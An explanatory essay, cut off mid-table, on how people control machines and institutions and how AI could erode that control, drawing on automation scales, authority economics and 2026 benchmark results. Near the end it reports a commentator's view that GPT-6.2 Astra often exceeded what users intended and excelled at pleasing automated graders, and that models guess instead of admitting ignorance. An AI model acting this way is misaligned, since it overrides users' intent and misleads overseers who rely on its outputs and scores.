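# Human control of machines and institutions, and how AI could erode it

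## What does it mean for people to control machines and institutions?

People control machines and institutions when they decide what machines, companies and governments do. A machine supplies force or speed, while a person decides what it is for and gives it instructions. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks that used to need human thought, has made this control a subject of study. Some AI now makes plans and decisions, and researchers disagree about how much control people will keep as AI improves.

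The control in dispute is *cognitive control*, which people have when their own judgement sets the goals and chooses the plans that machines and institutions carry out. It takes cognitive work, which is working out what to do and how, as opposed to physically doing it. Psychologists use "cognitive control" differently, to mean the mental processes by which a person directs attention, holds back impulses and keeps a goal in mind.

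### Four jobs, and one delivery firm

Controlling an activity involves four jobs: setting the goal, planning how to reach it, deciding to go ahead (or approving another party's plan), and carrying out the plan. A person baking bread at home does all four, while a chain of bakeries divides them among different people.

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided decisions inside organisations in nearly the same way: initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to adopt), implementation, and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the decision-makers' performance). Their list begins after somebody has set the goal, which in a company is broadly the interest of its owners. For questions about AI, setting the goal needs its own entry, since it is the job people seem least likely to hand over.

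Take an imaginary firm that delivers parcels in one town, and suppose that it lasts long enough to pass through four generations of equipment.

| Stage | Sets the goal | Makes the plan | Decides or approves | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse cart | Owner | Driver | Driver | Driver and horse |
| Lorry | Owner | Driver | Driver | Driver and engine |
| Lorry routed by software | Owner | Software | Driver, who may leave the route | Driver and engine |
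| Driverless fleet | Owner | Software | Software, with a supervisor who can stop a lorry | Lorry |

The move from cart to lorry changes only the last column. Engineers call this mechanisation, in which machines replace muscle but people still give the instructions. The muscle is usually human, though here much of it was the horse's. The driver of the plain lorry works out the round from their knowledge of the town. According to Predictive Analytics World, some drivers at UPS, the American parcel company, had run their routes this way for as long as 25 years before routing software arrived.

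Automation begins with the software, when instructions that a machine produces or runs replace human thought and decisions in a task. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes ORION, software that gives each of UPS's 55,000 American drivers an optimised route for each day's packages. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis of UPS valued a reduction of one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year. He recommended letting the software "make the little decisions" so that drivers could attend to safety and customers.

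Those little decisions can be hard to check from the cab. In Predictive Analytics World, Levis gives the hypothetical example of a route that has the driver skip the house across the street. Delivering there straight away might save a mile later in the day, but following the full route saves three, and the driver can't see that larger saving.

Planning also has layers, and a company can automate some before others. When the mapping company Esri interviewed Levis some years ago, a person at UPS still chose the vehicle and driver for each package. Levis saw no reason why ORION could not make that choice too, and UPS was working on it.

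Driverless trucks already carry freight in some places. *Lidl and Einride put Germany's first cab-less electric truck on public roads* (Salisbury, 2026) describes a truck with no seat for a driver, delivering goods to a Lidl supermarket. In Texas, Kodiak trucks were driving from Dallas to Houston in September 2026 without the safety observer taking control. Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Production is also growing. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that one supplier was aiming for a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

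In the imaginary firm, the owner of the driverless fleet still sets the goal, as the owner of the cart did. Machines now do the other three jobs, except that the supervisor can still call a halt.

A *tool* is a device whose holder decides how to use it, such as an ordinary lorry. An *agent* is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts on them. The lorry's driver was always an agent, and the driverless lorry may be one too, though people dispute whether AI systems in general are better thought of as tools or as agents. *Delegation* means giving another party authority to plan or decide on one's behalf, as the owner did in leaving the round to the driver long before any software existed. *Oversight* is a person's ability to understand, correct and stop what a system does.

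### Levels of automation

Between a driver who plans everything and a fleet that drives itself lie many intermediate arrangements, and engineers have had a scale for them since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying vehicles that work under the sea while a person steers them from a distance. They proposed the scale to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't, according to O’Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. In the wording that later became standard, its ten levels run roughly as follows:

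1. The person decides and does everything without help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports if the person asks.
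9. The computer acts and reports if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

The difference between levels five and six is easy to miss. At level five the machine acts only if a person approves, while at level six it acts unless a person objects in time. If that person is at lunch, the action goes ahead only at level six. A suggested route that the driver is free to ignore is at about level four, and a driverless fleet that reports each finished trip to the office is at about level seven.

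None of the first nine levels mentions who chose the task, so a firm could reach nearly the top of the scale while its owner still set the goal.

Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) quotes this remark and objects more fundamentally to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale, because this wrongly implies that more automation always means less control. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon cut more precisely in places that are hard to reach. People who ride in lifts or use cameras rely on a good deal of automation and still think of themselves as operating the device. Shneiderman therefore measures automation and human control separately and asks designers to aim for plenty of both, except in cases such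 as airbags, which have to act before any person could.

The objection succeeds against the single line. But in Shneiderman's favourable cases, the machines mostly carry out people's decisions, with perhaps a little low-level planning, so they leave human control where it was or extend its reach. The robot steadies the cut after the surgeon has decided to operate and where, and the lift goes to the floor a person has chosen. These cases don't show that people would keep as much control if machines took over the planning and the deciding, which has to be argued case by case.

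A newer scale is based instead on the role left for the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and names five user roles. An *operator* does the long-range planning and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and work with the agent. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when a specified risk requires approval, and an *observer* can only watch. The descriptions of these last two roles follow *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts all five roles and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank.

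Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose model, software and task stay the same while the user's role changes. The task is to help someone understand the economic effects of generative AI. As an operator, the user picks the reports to read and the agent offers summaries. As a consultant, the user comments on a research plan that the agent wrote, and may have no way of taking over the work directly. The agent is equally capable in both cases, so they conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. That seems right, but developers may still choose more autonomy if customers prefer an agent that asks fewer questions.

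### Authority and ability

Control can mean having the authority to decide or being able to decide well, and a person can lose either one and keep the other. Suppose the supervisor of the driverless fleet has every right to stop a lorry or change its route, but has never driven in the town and cannot tell a clever detour from a mistake. The supervisor is clearly in control in the first sense, but hardly at all in the second.

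The driver with 25 years on the same round shows the opposite case. Chuck Holland of UPS told Dataversity that some drivers still planned better routes than ORION, the company's routing algorithm, and that UPS encouraged them to do what they believed was right where the algorithm fell short. Those drivers had both the ability and the authority to choose their routes. If UPS withdrew its permission, they would know their streets as well as before but could no longer act on that knowledge by overriding ORION.

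Economists have a model of how authority comes apart from control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A boss has the formal authority to choose a project, and a subordinate can investigate the possibilities and recommend one. The boss, by putting in effort, learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*; the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss does best to accept the recommendation, because choosing blindly could be much worse. Her expected payoff is

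*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project, *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to inform herself, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the subordinate's favourite serves her.

In a made-up example, the boss is informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time. The boss's own choice then prevails in 10% of cases and the subordinate's in 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither is informed and nothing happens. If their interests match perfectly, so that *α* is 1, the boss expects 0.91*B* before her costs. If *α* is one half, she expects about 0.5*B*. She has the same formal authority and approves just as many proposals in both cases, but how much she benefits depends mostly on whether the subordinate wants what she wants.

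Approving without checking is also the boss's best policy, given how little she knows, and Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency make a boss more likely to do this. Their model is about people in firms, and it assumes that a boss can always become better informed by putting in more effort. That may not be true when the subordinate is software whose reasoning nobody in the firm can follow.

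Researchers on human oversight of AI have made a similar division. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that an overseer must meet: causal power (being able to change what happens), epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer who is having a seizure lacks self-control, and one who can't be bothered to do the job lacks the right intentions. Causal power differs from authority, which matters for machines because the fleet supervisor may have an undisputed right to stop a lorry but a stop button that doesn't work.

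Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the means to act on it. They warn that bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The EU's AI Act also requires both understanding and power. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*), so a job title, which supplies only authority, is not enough.

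### Why institutions need cooperation

People control a company or a government through the same four jobs they do to control a machine, and institutions have depended on human minds at least as heavily as machines have. A law, for example, has no effect until somebody reads it, decides what it means for the case at hand, and acts.

People delegate in this way partly because others have knowledge they lack. Fama and Jensen argue that in large organisations, the detailed information needed for good decisions is scattered among many people and hard to pass on, so it makes sense to let those who have it propose and carry out decisions. The people at the top keep control by having someone else ratify the proposals and monitor how they are carried out.

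People who receive authority in this way also gain some power to withhold their cooperation. The economist Herbert Simon defined a boss's authority in terms of the worker's consent. The worker lets the boss choose the action, but only within a range that Simon called the "area of acceptance". The sociologist Max Weber observed that officials can have substantial control over a bureaucracy even though they own none of its equipment. Aghion and Tirole build on both Simon's definition and Weber's observation.

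The owner of the delivery firm might issue a rule that every parcel must arrive by noon, whatever the weather. On an icy morning, a dispatcher might decide that the owner didn't mean to include ice, or a driver might refuse to go up a hill. The owner can dismiss the driver but then has to find another one willing to go. If the owner gives the same rule to a driverless fleet, there may be no dispatcher to interpret it and no driver to refuse. The lorries will then attempt the hill unless someone has programmed an exception in advance.

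Refusal is not always good, because a clerk who can quietly ignore an unjust order can also ignore a just one. Elected governments complain, with some reason, about officials who stall their policies. Still, anyone who wanted to run a company or a state has needed many other people to cooperate, and those people's judgement limited what a leader could do.

The central claim in the debate is that human control has rested partly on the inability of machines to think, and that AI may remove that support. A lorry needed a driver and a rule needed a clerk to apply it because nothing else could do the work, not because a law required them. People also control machines and institutions through property rights, courts, elections and off switches, which may hold even after the older support has gone. If these fail too, people would lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which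 writers on AI risk call disempowerment and describe in several forms.

Some researchers think this worry is misconceived. Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022), in *Human augmentation, not replacement*, call full autonomy a myth, arguing that humans will always have to define a machine's intentions. But they accept that machines that select actions challenge human agency and power, and they are concerned about workers who end up serving the machine.

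If their argument works, it protects the first of the four jobs. The owner of the driverless fleet has kept that job and given up nearly everything else. A goal such as cheap delivery by noon leaves many choices open, including whose street gets the traffic and which customers wait. Instructions to a machine don't always come from a person, either. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, because agents already call on other agents. Such a chain may still begin with a person's intention, with agents further down making most of the decisions.

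## Why did machines need human minds for so long?

For most of history, people were the only source of instructions for the machines they built. A windmill could turn a millstone all night, but a miller had to decide what to grind, how finely, and when to stop. In *Hardware and software* (2024), the economists Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka build a theory of production on this dependence. They argue that making anything requires a physical action, which uses energy, and instructions, which are the information that describes the action and sets it going.

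They call whatever performs the action *hardware* and whatever supplies the instructions *software*, using both words much more broadly than most people do. In a bakery, the baker's arms and the oven are hardware, while the baker's sense of when the dough has risen and the program in the oven's timer are software.

Economists more often divide the inputs to production into capital and labour, which puts the baker's arms and the baker's knowledge in the same category. Growiec and colleagues separate the two because different machines replace them. A mixer can do the work of the arms, and a program might replace some of the knowledge, but a stronger mixer can't make up for not knowing the ingredients.

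### The formula

They write the output of a whole economy as

*Y* = *F*(*ζN* + *K*, *A*(*hN* + *ψχK*)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *Y* is output, the total value that the economy adds (its GDP).
- *N* is the number of workers.
- *ζ* (zeta) is the physical work each worker supplies, in the same units as machinery.
- *K* is physical capital, which includes computers as well as ordinary machines.
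- *A* is technological knowledge, a stock of useful methods and designs that people and computers can both apply.
- *h* is the average skill of a worker.
- *χ* (chi) is the share of physical capital that can run programs, between 0 and 1. Growiec and colleagues call this part of capital *compute*.
- *ψ* (psi) is the skill of the programs, meaning how well they can perform the tasks that the knowledge in *A* covers.
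- *F* is the function that turns hardware and software into output. More of either input raises output, but by less and less each time, and if either is zero, output is zero.

The first expression inside the brackets is hardware, the sum of muscle and machines. The second is software, the sum of human cognitive work (*AhN*) and digital software (*AψχK*). The plus signs reflect the assumption that, for a given task, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine pushes the load, or whether a person or a program supplies the instructions.

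Before computers, *χ* was zero and the software term was just *AhN*. If everyone in such an economy still did physical work but contributed no thought, *h* would be zero, and so would software. Output would then be zero too, because *F* gives zero whenever software is zero. Building a million more machines would raise *K* but leave output at zero.

But once *χ* is above zero, an economy with *h* at zero still has *AψχK* units of software and still produces something. Setting *h* to zero removes only the thinking that people would do today. It leaves the knowledge in *A*, most of which was worked out by earlier people. But Growiec and colleagues use a similar formula for research, so computers can also add to *A*.

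Human cognitive work depends on how many people there are and how skilled they can become, and both increase slowly. Digital software, by contrast, can expand to fill all the available compute, because a program costs almost nothing to copy. Growiec and colleagues note that processing power and data volumes double every two or three years, while the world economy takes 20 or 30 years to double.

### Muscle first, then thought

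The same formula describes several periods of economic history. In a farming economy without engines, *χ* is zero and *K* is little more than a fixed amount of land, so output per worker has a ceiling however much people know. A medieval village that understood crops perfectly would still have run short of workers and land.

The Industrial Revolution, from about 1800, removed that limit by adding machines with their own source of energy. This was mechanisation, which changes the hardware term but not the software term. As machines multiplied, instructions became the scarce input, so human thought became more valuable, demand grew for people who could supply instructions, and wages rose. If machines do all the physical work, *ζ* is zero and the formula becomes *Y* = *F*(*K*, *AhN*). This is the standard textbook model of capital and labour, though on this reading the labour consists entirely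 of thinking.

If people still do some physical work, setting *χ* to zero in the formula gives another model that economists already use, in which machines replace unskilled workers but need skilled ones. Growiec and colleagues' explanation is that unskilled workers mostly supply muscle, which an engine also supplies, while skilled workers mostly supply instructions, which an engine lacks.

Large-scale automation began with the Digital Revolution, which is dated to about 1980. Digital software then started to replace human thought.

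Growiec and colleagues argue that we shouldn't be reassured by the fact that new jobs have always appeared when machines destroyed old ones. During the Industrial Revolution, workers whose muscles were no longer needed could move into jobs that required thought. As far as physical labour goes, Growiec and colleagues write, "we have long gone the way of horses". That experience is no guide to what happens when machines take over the thinking too. Their argument removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that machines will replace human thought as completely as they replaced muscle.

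If that happened, the formula would approach *Y* ≈ *K* · *F*(1, *Aψ̄χ̄*), where the bars mark the highest values that program skill and the share of compute reach. The number of workers would no longer appear in it, and growth would depend on how fast the economy could add computers.

### The Jacquard loom

In 1804, Joseph Marie Jacquard invented a loom that wove patterned silk and was controlled by punched cards. Each card determined which threads the loom would lift for one pass of the shuttle. On older looms, an assistant lifted those threads by hand. Growiec and colleagues count the Jacquard loom among the first programmable devices, so strictly speaking, *χ* rose slightly above zero more than a century before the electronic computer.

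One person had drawn the loom's pattern, and another had punched it into the cards. The loom only carried out their instructions. Most twentieth-century software was similar. For a payroll, for example, a programmer worked out the rules and the computer applied them to thousands of employees every month. The program could run correctly without further thought from programmers until tax law changed, and then someone had to revise the rules.

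Growiec and colleagues treat AI as an acceleration of a change that had already started, rather than a revolution of its own. They compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which arrived partway through the industrial era. AI programs give instructions to hardware, as older programs did, although they can also improve with experience and data. Treating AI this way is reasonable for modeling output, but the ability to learn matters more for questions of control, because a system that learns from data forms some of its own instructions, which a person may never have thought of.

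### A worked example

Growiec and colleagues leave the exact shape of *F* open. The following illustration uses invented numbers and a simple function that meets their conditions:

*Y* = 2 / (1/*X* + 1/*S*),

where *X* is hardware and *S* is software. The economy starts with plenty of machinery and 10 units of instructions, all from people.

| Situation | *X* | *S* | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply all the instructions | 100 | 10 | 18.2 |
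| Hardware doubles | 200 | 10 | 19.0 |
| Human thought doubles instead | 100 | 20 | 33.3 |
| Machines add 90 units of instructions to the original 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People then withdraw their 10 units | 100 | 90 | 94.7 |
| People withdraw their 10 units with no machine instructions | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the hardware raises output by about 5%, while doubling human thought raises it by about 83%. Even infinite hardware would raise output only to 20. In an economy like this, there is a strong reason to educate people and keep them willing to work.

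After machines add their 90 units, people contribute as much as before, and the economy is more than five times as productive. But if people stopped thinking, output would fall by only about 5%, whereas before it would have fallen to zero. A driver who refuses to take a lorry up an icy hill has much less influence than before, even if the driver is as skilled and as right about the hill as ever.

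The loss of influence can be gradual. If machines had added only 10 units, people would have supplied half of all instructions, and withdrawing human thought would have cut output by about 45%.

### One step that only people can do

The example treats human and machine instructions as interchangeable everywhere, but Growiec and colleagues warn that they may not be. They describe a two-step task in which a computer can do the first step but only a person can do the second. Human and machine thinking then complement each other across the whole task, even though a computer could fully replace people in the first step. If the task is essential and nobody can find a way around the second step, human thought stays essential too.

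In the illustration, suppose that every instruction takes two steps of equal effort and that only people can do the second. Once machines handle the first step, people can spend all their effort on the second and complete twice as many instructions, so *S* rises from 10 to 20 and output rises to about 33. Adding more machines to the first step then lengthens the queue for a human decision without raising output further, and if people withdraw, output is zero again.

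When machines can do every step of a task but one, the people who can do the remaining step, who may be few, have leverage. Their leverage depends on machines being unable to do that step. If the law merely reserves it for people, as when a firm must get a human signature, the firm needs the signatory only until the law changes. Being indispensable also doesn't put anyone in charge. Stokers were essential to steamships and could stop one by putting down their shovels, but they didn't choose where it went.

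Forecasts from this framework depend mainly on whether some essential step will always need people. Growiec and colleagues expect full automation eventually and assume that nothing physical prevents software from performing any cognitive task that people can. This is a premise of their model, which they support by citing other writers and surveys of AI experts. If even one essential step resists automation, human thought limits growth indefinitely in their equations. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a plainer summary for readers concerned about AI risk, Growiec says that human thought and software have so far been complements because people still have to do some of the work.

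### What the American figures show

Growiec and colleagues tested the framework on the United States from 1968 to 2019. They used descriptions of almost 1,000 occupations to divide each job into manual and cognitive work, and combined these with records of hours worked. They then divided investment into physical capital and digital software, partly based on the kinds of equipment people use in manual and cognitive jobs. GDP grew by 2.7% a year over the period.

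| Input | Growth per year | Share of GDP growth | Share if the content of jobs changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 27.9% | 47.4% |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 23.7% | 12.4% |
| Human physical labour | 0.8% | 6.1% | −4.1% |

Software in the broad sense, from both people and computers, grew by 3.5% a year, about twice as fast as hardware. Mechanisation, the machines' part in hardware, rose by about 60% over the period. Automation, the machines' part in software, rose by about 88% and was ahead of mechanisation after the early 2000s.

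The main calculation assumes that a given job involved the same mix of manual and cognitive work in 1968 as in 2019, which is unlikely. For the last column, Growiec and colleagues let the mix change, using West German data on how tasks within jobs had shifted. In that version, digital software contributed the most to growth, ahead of human thought. Which of the two contributed more therefore depends on the assumption, but human thought accounts for about two-fifths of growth either way.

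Their fitted model treats muscle and machines as perfect substitutes, but not thought and software. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that production requires some of both. The value is 0.83 for hardware and software, and 0.36 for human cognitive work and digital software. With a value that low, output would still fall to zero without human thought, no matter how much software the country had. By this account, the US economy in 2019 was closer to the one with one human step than to the one that loses 5%.

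The evidence for that is fairly weak. Growiec and colleagues chose elasticities that roughly reproduce American growth, workers' share of income, and the extra pay for cognitive work, rather than estimating them directly. They also assumed that better knowledge made thought and software 1.5% more productive every year. Their data end in 2019, before software could write an essay or a computer program on request.

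### Knowing more than we can tell

An engineer can replace a horse's muscle without understanding it, because a steam engine only has to deliver the same force. Replacing thought used to be harder, because computers followed rules that programmers had written down, and people often cannot state the rules they follow.

People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how they do it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In an earlier book, he gave the example of cyclists, who stay upright by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on the angle of their lean and the square of their speed. Very few cyclists know this rule, and learning it from a book would not stop a beginner from falling off.

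The dispatcher who decided that "whatever the weather" didn't include ice was using tacit knowledge. A programmer could add an exception for ice but would still miss other cases, such as a flood, a funeral procession blocking the road, or a customer just home from hospital who can't get to the door. A good dispatcher handles these without a list. Programmers therefore automated work whose rules somebody could write out, such as payrolls and bookings, and left the rest to people.

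Machine learning avoids the problem because nobody has to state the rule. A program adjusts itself over a very large number of examples until its answers are good enough. It can learn to recognise faces this way even though its programmers can't explain how they do it themselves. Tacit knowledge is therefore much less of an obstacle where examples are plentiful or where a program can learn by trial and error. The rule a program learns is often tacit too, in that nobody can read it off the finished system.

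### The Fitts list

Engineers had asked which work to give to machines well before any of this was possible. In 1951, a group under the American psychologist Paul Fitts wrote a report on the future of air traffic control, and it included a list of 11 abilities, divided by whether people or the machines of the day were better at them. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint it. In shortened form it runs:

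| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
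| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Deductive reasoning means working out what must follow from given premises, and inductive reasoning means working out a general rule from particular cases. The left-hand column lists much of what a person needs to decide what should happen next, and several of its entries involve tacit knowledge.

Fitts and his colleagues cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines people might build. In 1962, Fitts went further and argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs some function, engineers could presumably build a device to do it at least as well. Humans would then remain better than machines at a function only because nobody yet understood how people perform it. Machine learning has weakened even that barrier, because its results don't depend on anyone understanding the ability first.

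The list has many critics, including Dekker and Woods, whose objection De Winter and Dodou describe. Dekker and Woods reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They argue that a computer changes a person's work and creates new strengths and weaknesses, rather than simply filling a gap the person leaves. De Winter and Dodou accept that the list leaves out a great deal, including fatigue, job satisfaction and how people and machines can share a task. But they defend it as a rough theory of what people automate, which is mostly what machines do better. The critics are right about designing a cockpit, where how pilot and machine work together can matter more than which is better at what. The rough theory is more useful for explaining why people stayed necessary for so long, and it implies that people become less necessary as fewer abilities remain in the left-hand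 column.

By 2015, public opinion favoured machines in three of the six abilities in which the 1951 Fitts list had put people ahead. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students whether people surpass machines or machines surpass people on each of the list's 11 statements. They also put these questions to 2,948 people from 103 countries through a crowdsourcing service. Respondents now put machines ahead in detection, perception and long-term memory, but still put people ahead in improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement.

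The survey measured beliefs, which could be wrong in either direction. Respondents also had to compare people with machines in general, so someone who said that machines perceive better may have been thinking of a telescope or a face-recognition program. De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 report anticipated some of these apparent disagreements.

### Improvisation and induction in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the organisation ARC Prize, tests both improvisation and inductive reasoning fairly directly. Players receive no instructions and have to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are, and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but in the spring of 2026 the leading AI models could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus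 4.7.

Memory was part of the problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game after the company's engineers let it keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense that reasoning when it grew long. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the game's first level.

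The next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September and 99.9% on a setup that kept its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of moves that successful players needed on each level. With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI, because a machine might solve a game only by trying far more things.

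Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It used a shorthand, invented as it went along, to record each game's rules, the position of every object and the moves it still planned to make. Working out the rules is inductive reasoning in the sense of the 1951 list, and inventing the shorthand is a decent example of improvising.

The setup behind the higher score let the model remember its own reasoning from one move to the next. The human players could do the same, so this makes the comparison fairer if anything, though some would object that the setup was adapted to OpenAI's models. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report on its launch, reports that the model used 64.1% fewer moves than the human baseline on the 25 public games.

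A good score also no longer requires a giant company's computers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a freely available model on a single graphics card, with no internet access, and scored 75.56 on the test's public leaderboard. The system kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out.

These games are small, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas the rules a dispatcher follows on an icy morning may change by the afternoon. ARC Prize itself points out these limits of the games and does not regard Astra's result as proof of AI that can learn anything a person can.

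Unsolved mathematics problems are a harder test in one respect, because people had tried and failed to solve them. The 1951 list assigned deductive reasoning to machines, but it was referring to calculation. Finding a new proof also requires guessing which approach might work and changing course when it doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had struggled with the puzzle games, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about whether loops in a network can be chosen to cover every link exactly twice.

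These results make it hard to count inductive reasoning as an advantage humans have over machines, and it is doubtful at best that improvisation is still one. But mathematical proofs and puzzle games both have a clear test of success. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, called the model impressive but expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

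### Judgement

Judgement, the last entry in the column, is the hardest to test, partly because the word covers several abilities. One is working out what somebody wants. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty understanding what its user was asking for. It often did more than the user had intended, and it was very good at producing what an automated grader would rate highly. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". This is one experienced user's opinion of one model, but the weakness it describes would be serious in anything that has to interpret an owner's instructions.

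Judgement also includes recognising when one doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and records how often, when a model can't answer correctly, it guesses instead of admitting ignorance. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

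The model that scored perfectly on the puzzle games guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer. The spread between models is just as important, because similar rates across all of them might have pointed to a limit on what this kind of machine can do. A rate of 4% suggests that developers can greatly reduce this guessing, although a model can also achieve a low rate by declining questions it could have answered, and admitting ignorance is only a small part of judging well.

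Of the six, judgement has the strongest case for being something people still do better. But the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that people have lost their lead in inductive reasoning. Neither Mowshowitz's complaint nor the guessing rates include a human baseline like the one for ARC-AGI-3, and people also misread instructions and bluff.

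## What would it mean for a machine to operate itself?

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compares AI with Gutenberg's printing press. The press could copy the Bible, but it couldn't write a commentary on it or a new holy book, so people still had to decide what to print. AI can write both, and Harari concludes that it is an agent and not a tool, and that the main risk is that people will lose control of it.

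At Davos in January 2026, Harari made the same case by comparing AI to a knife. The person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, he argued, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" (quoted in The News, *When AI decides*, 2026).

Harari's comparison with the printing press is fair, but it doesn't show that people will lose control of AI. People have long used things that decide for themselves. A guard dog is a weapon that decides when to bite, and the horse that pulled a delivery cart could bolt. Their owners stayed in charge because they could train the animals, tie them up and replace them. Whether people stay in charge of AI also depends on what it can do besides decide.

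### A dispute partly about a word

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, had already answered an earlier version of the claim, which Harari made on *The Daily Show*. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) defines an agent as something that acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, correcting one's own conduct) and self-reflexivity (roughly, examining one's own thoughts and motives). Margaryan argues that machines currently can't do these things, so AI is an advanced tool. Talk of AI as a rival, in Margaryan's view, moves agency from people to whoever designs and controls the machines, though it seems to move it to the machines themselves.

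Much of this disagreement is about the word "agent". Suppose a firm asks an AI system to keep a vending machine stocked, and the system finds suppliers, compares them and sets prices. Harari and Margaryan could agree about everything the system did and still disagree about whether it was an agent. It would be an agent in the sense used so far, which doesn't require self-reflection.

Other parts of the dispute are factual. Margaryan claims that machines lack forethought, which looks doubtful now that GPT-6 Astra has recorded the moves it still planned to make in its puzzle games. The claim that power goes to the designers holds only if they can predict and correct what their system does, and no definition of "agent" can establish that.

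Margaryan also recommends that AI remain firmly under human control. Harari would have little reason to object, and the recommendation gives some support to Harari's worry, because nobody needs to insist that a hammer remain under human control. Margaryan also warns that people may become too dependent on AI tools and the logic built into them.

### Five things a machine might do without people

The question "tool or agent?" lumps together abilities that a machine can have separately. The knife that chooses to murder someone instead of cutting salad has chosen its own purpose, while a machine that writes a Bible commentary on request has only worked out how to do what somebody asked. A machine could be independent of people in at least five ways, which the imaginary delivery firm illustrates.

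| What the machine does without people | In the delivery firm | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a fixed program | A lorry follows the same programmed loop every day | The goal, the plan and everything else |
| Chooses a plan for a given goal | Software works out today's routes | The goal, money, equipment and repairs |
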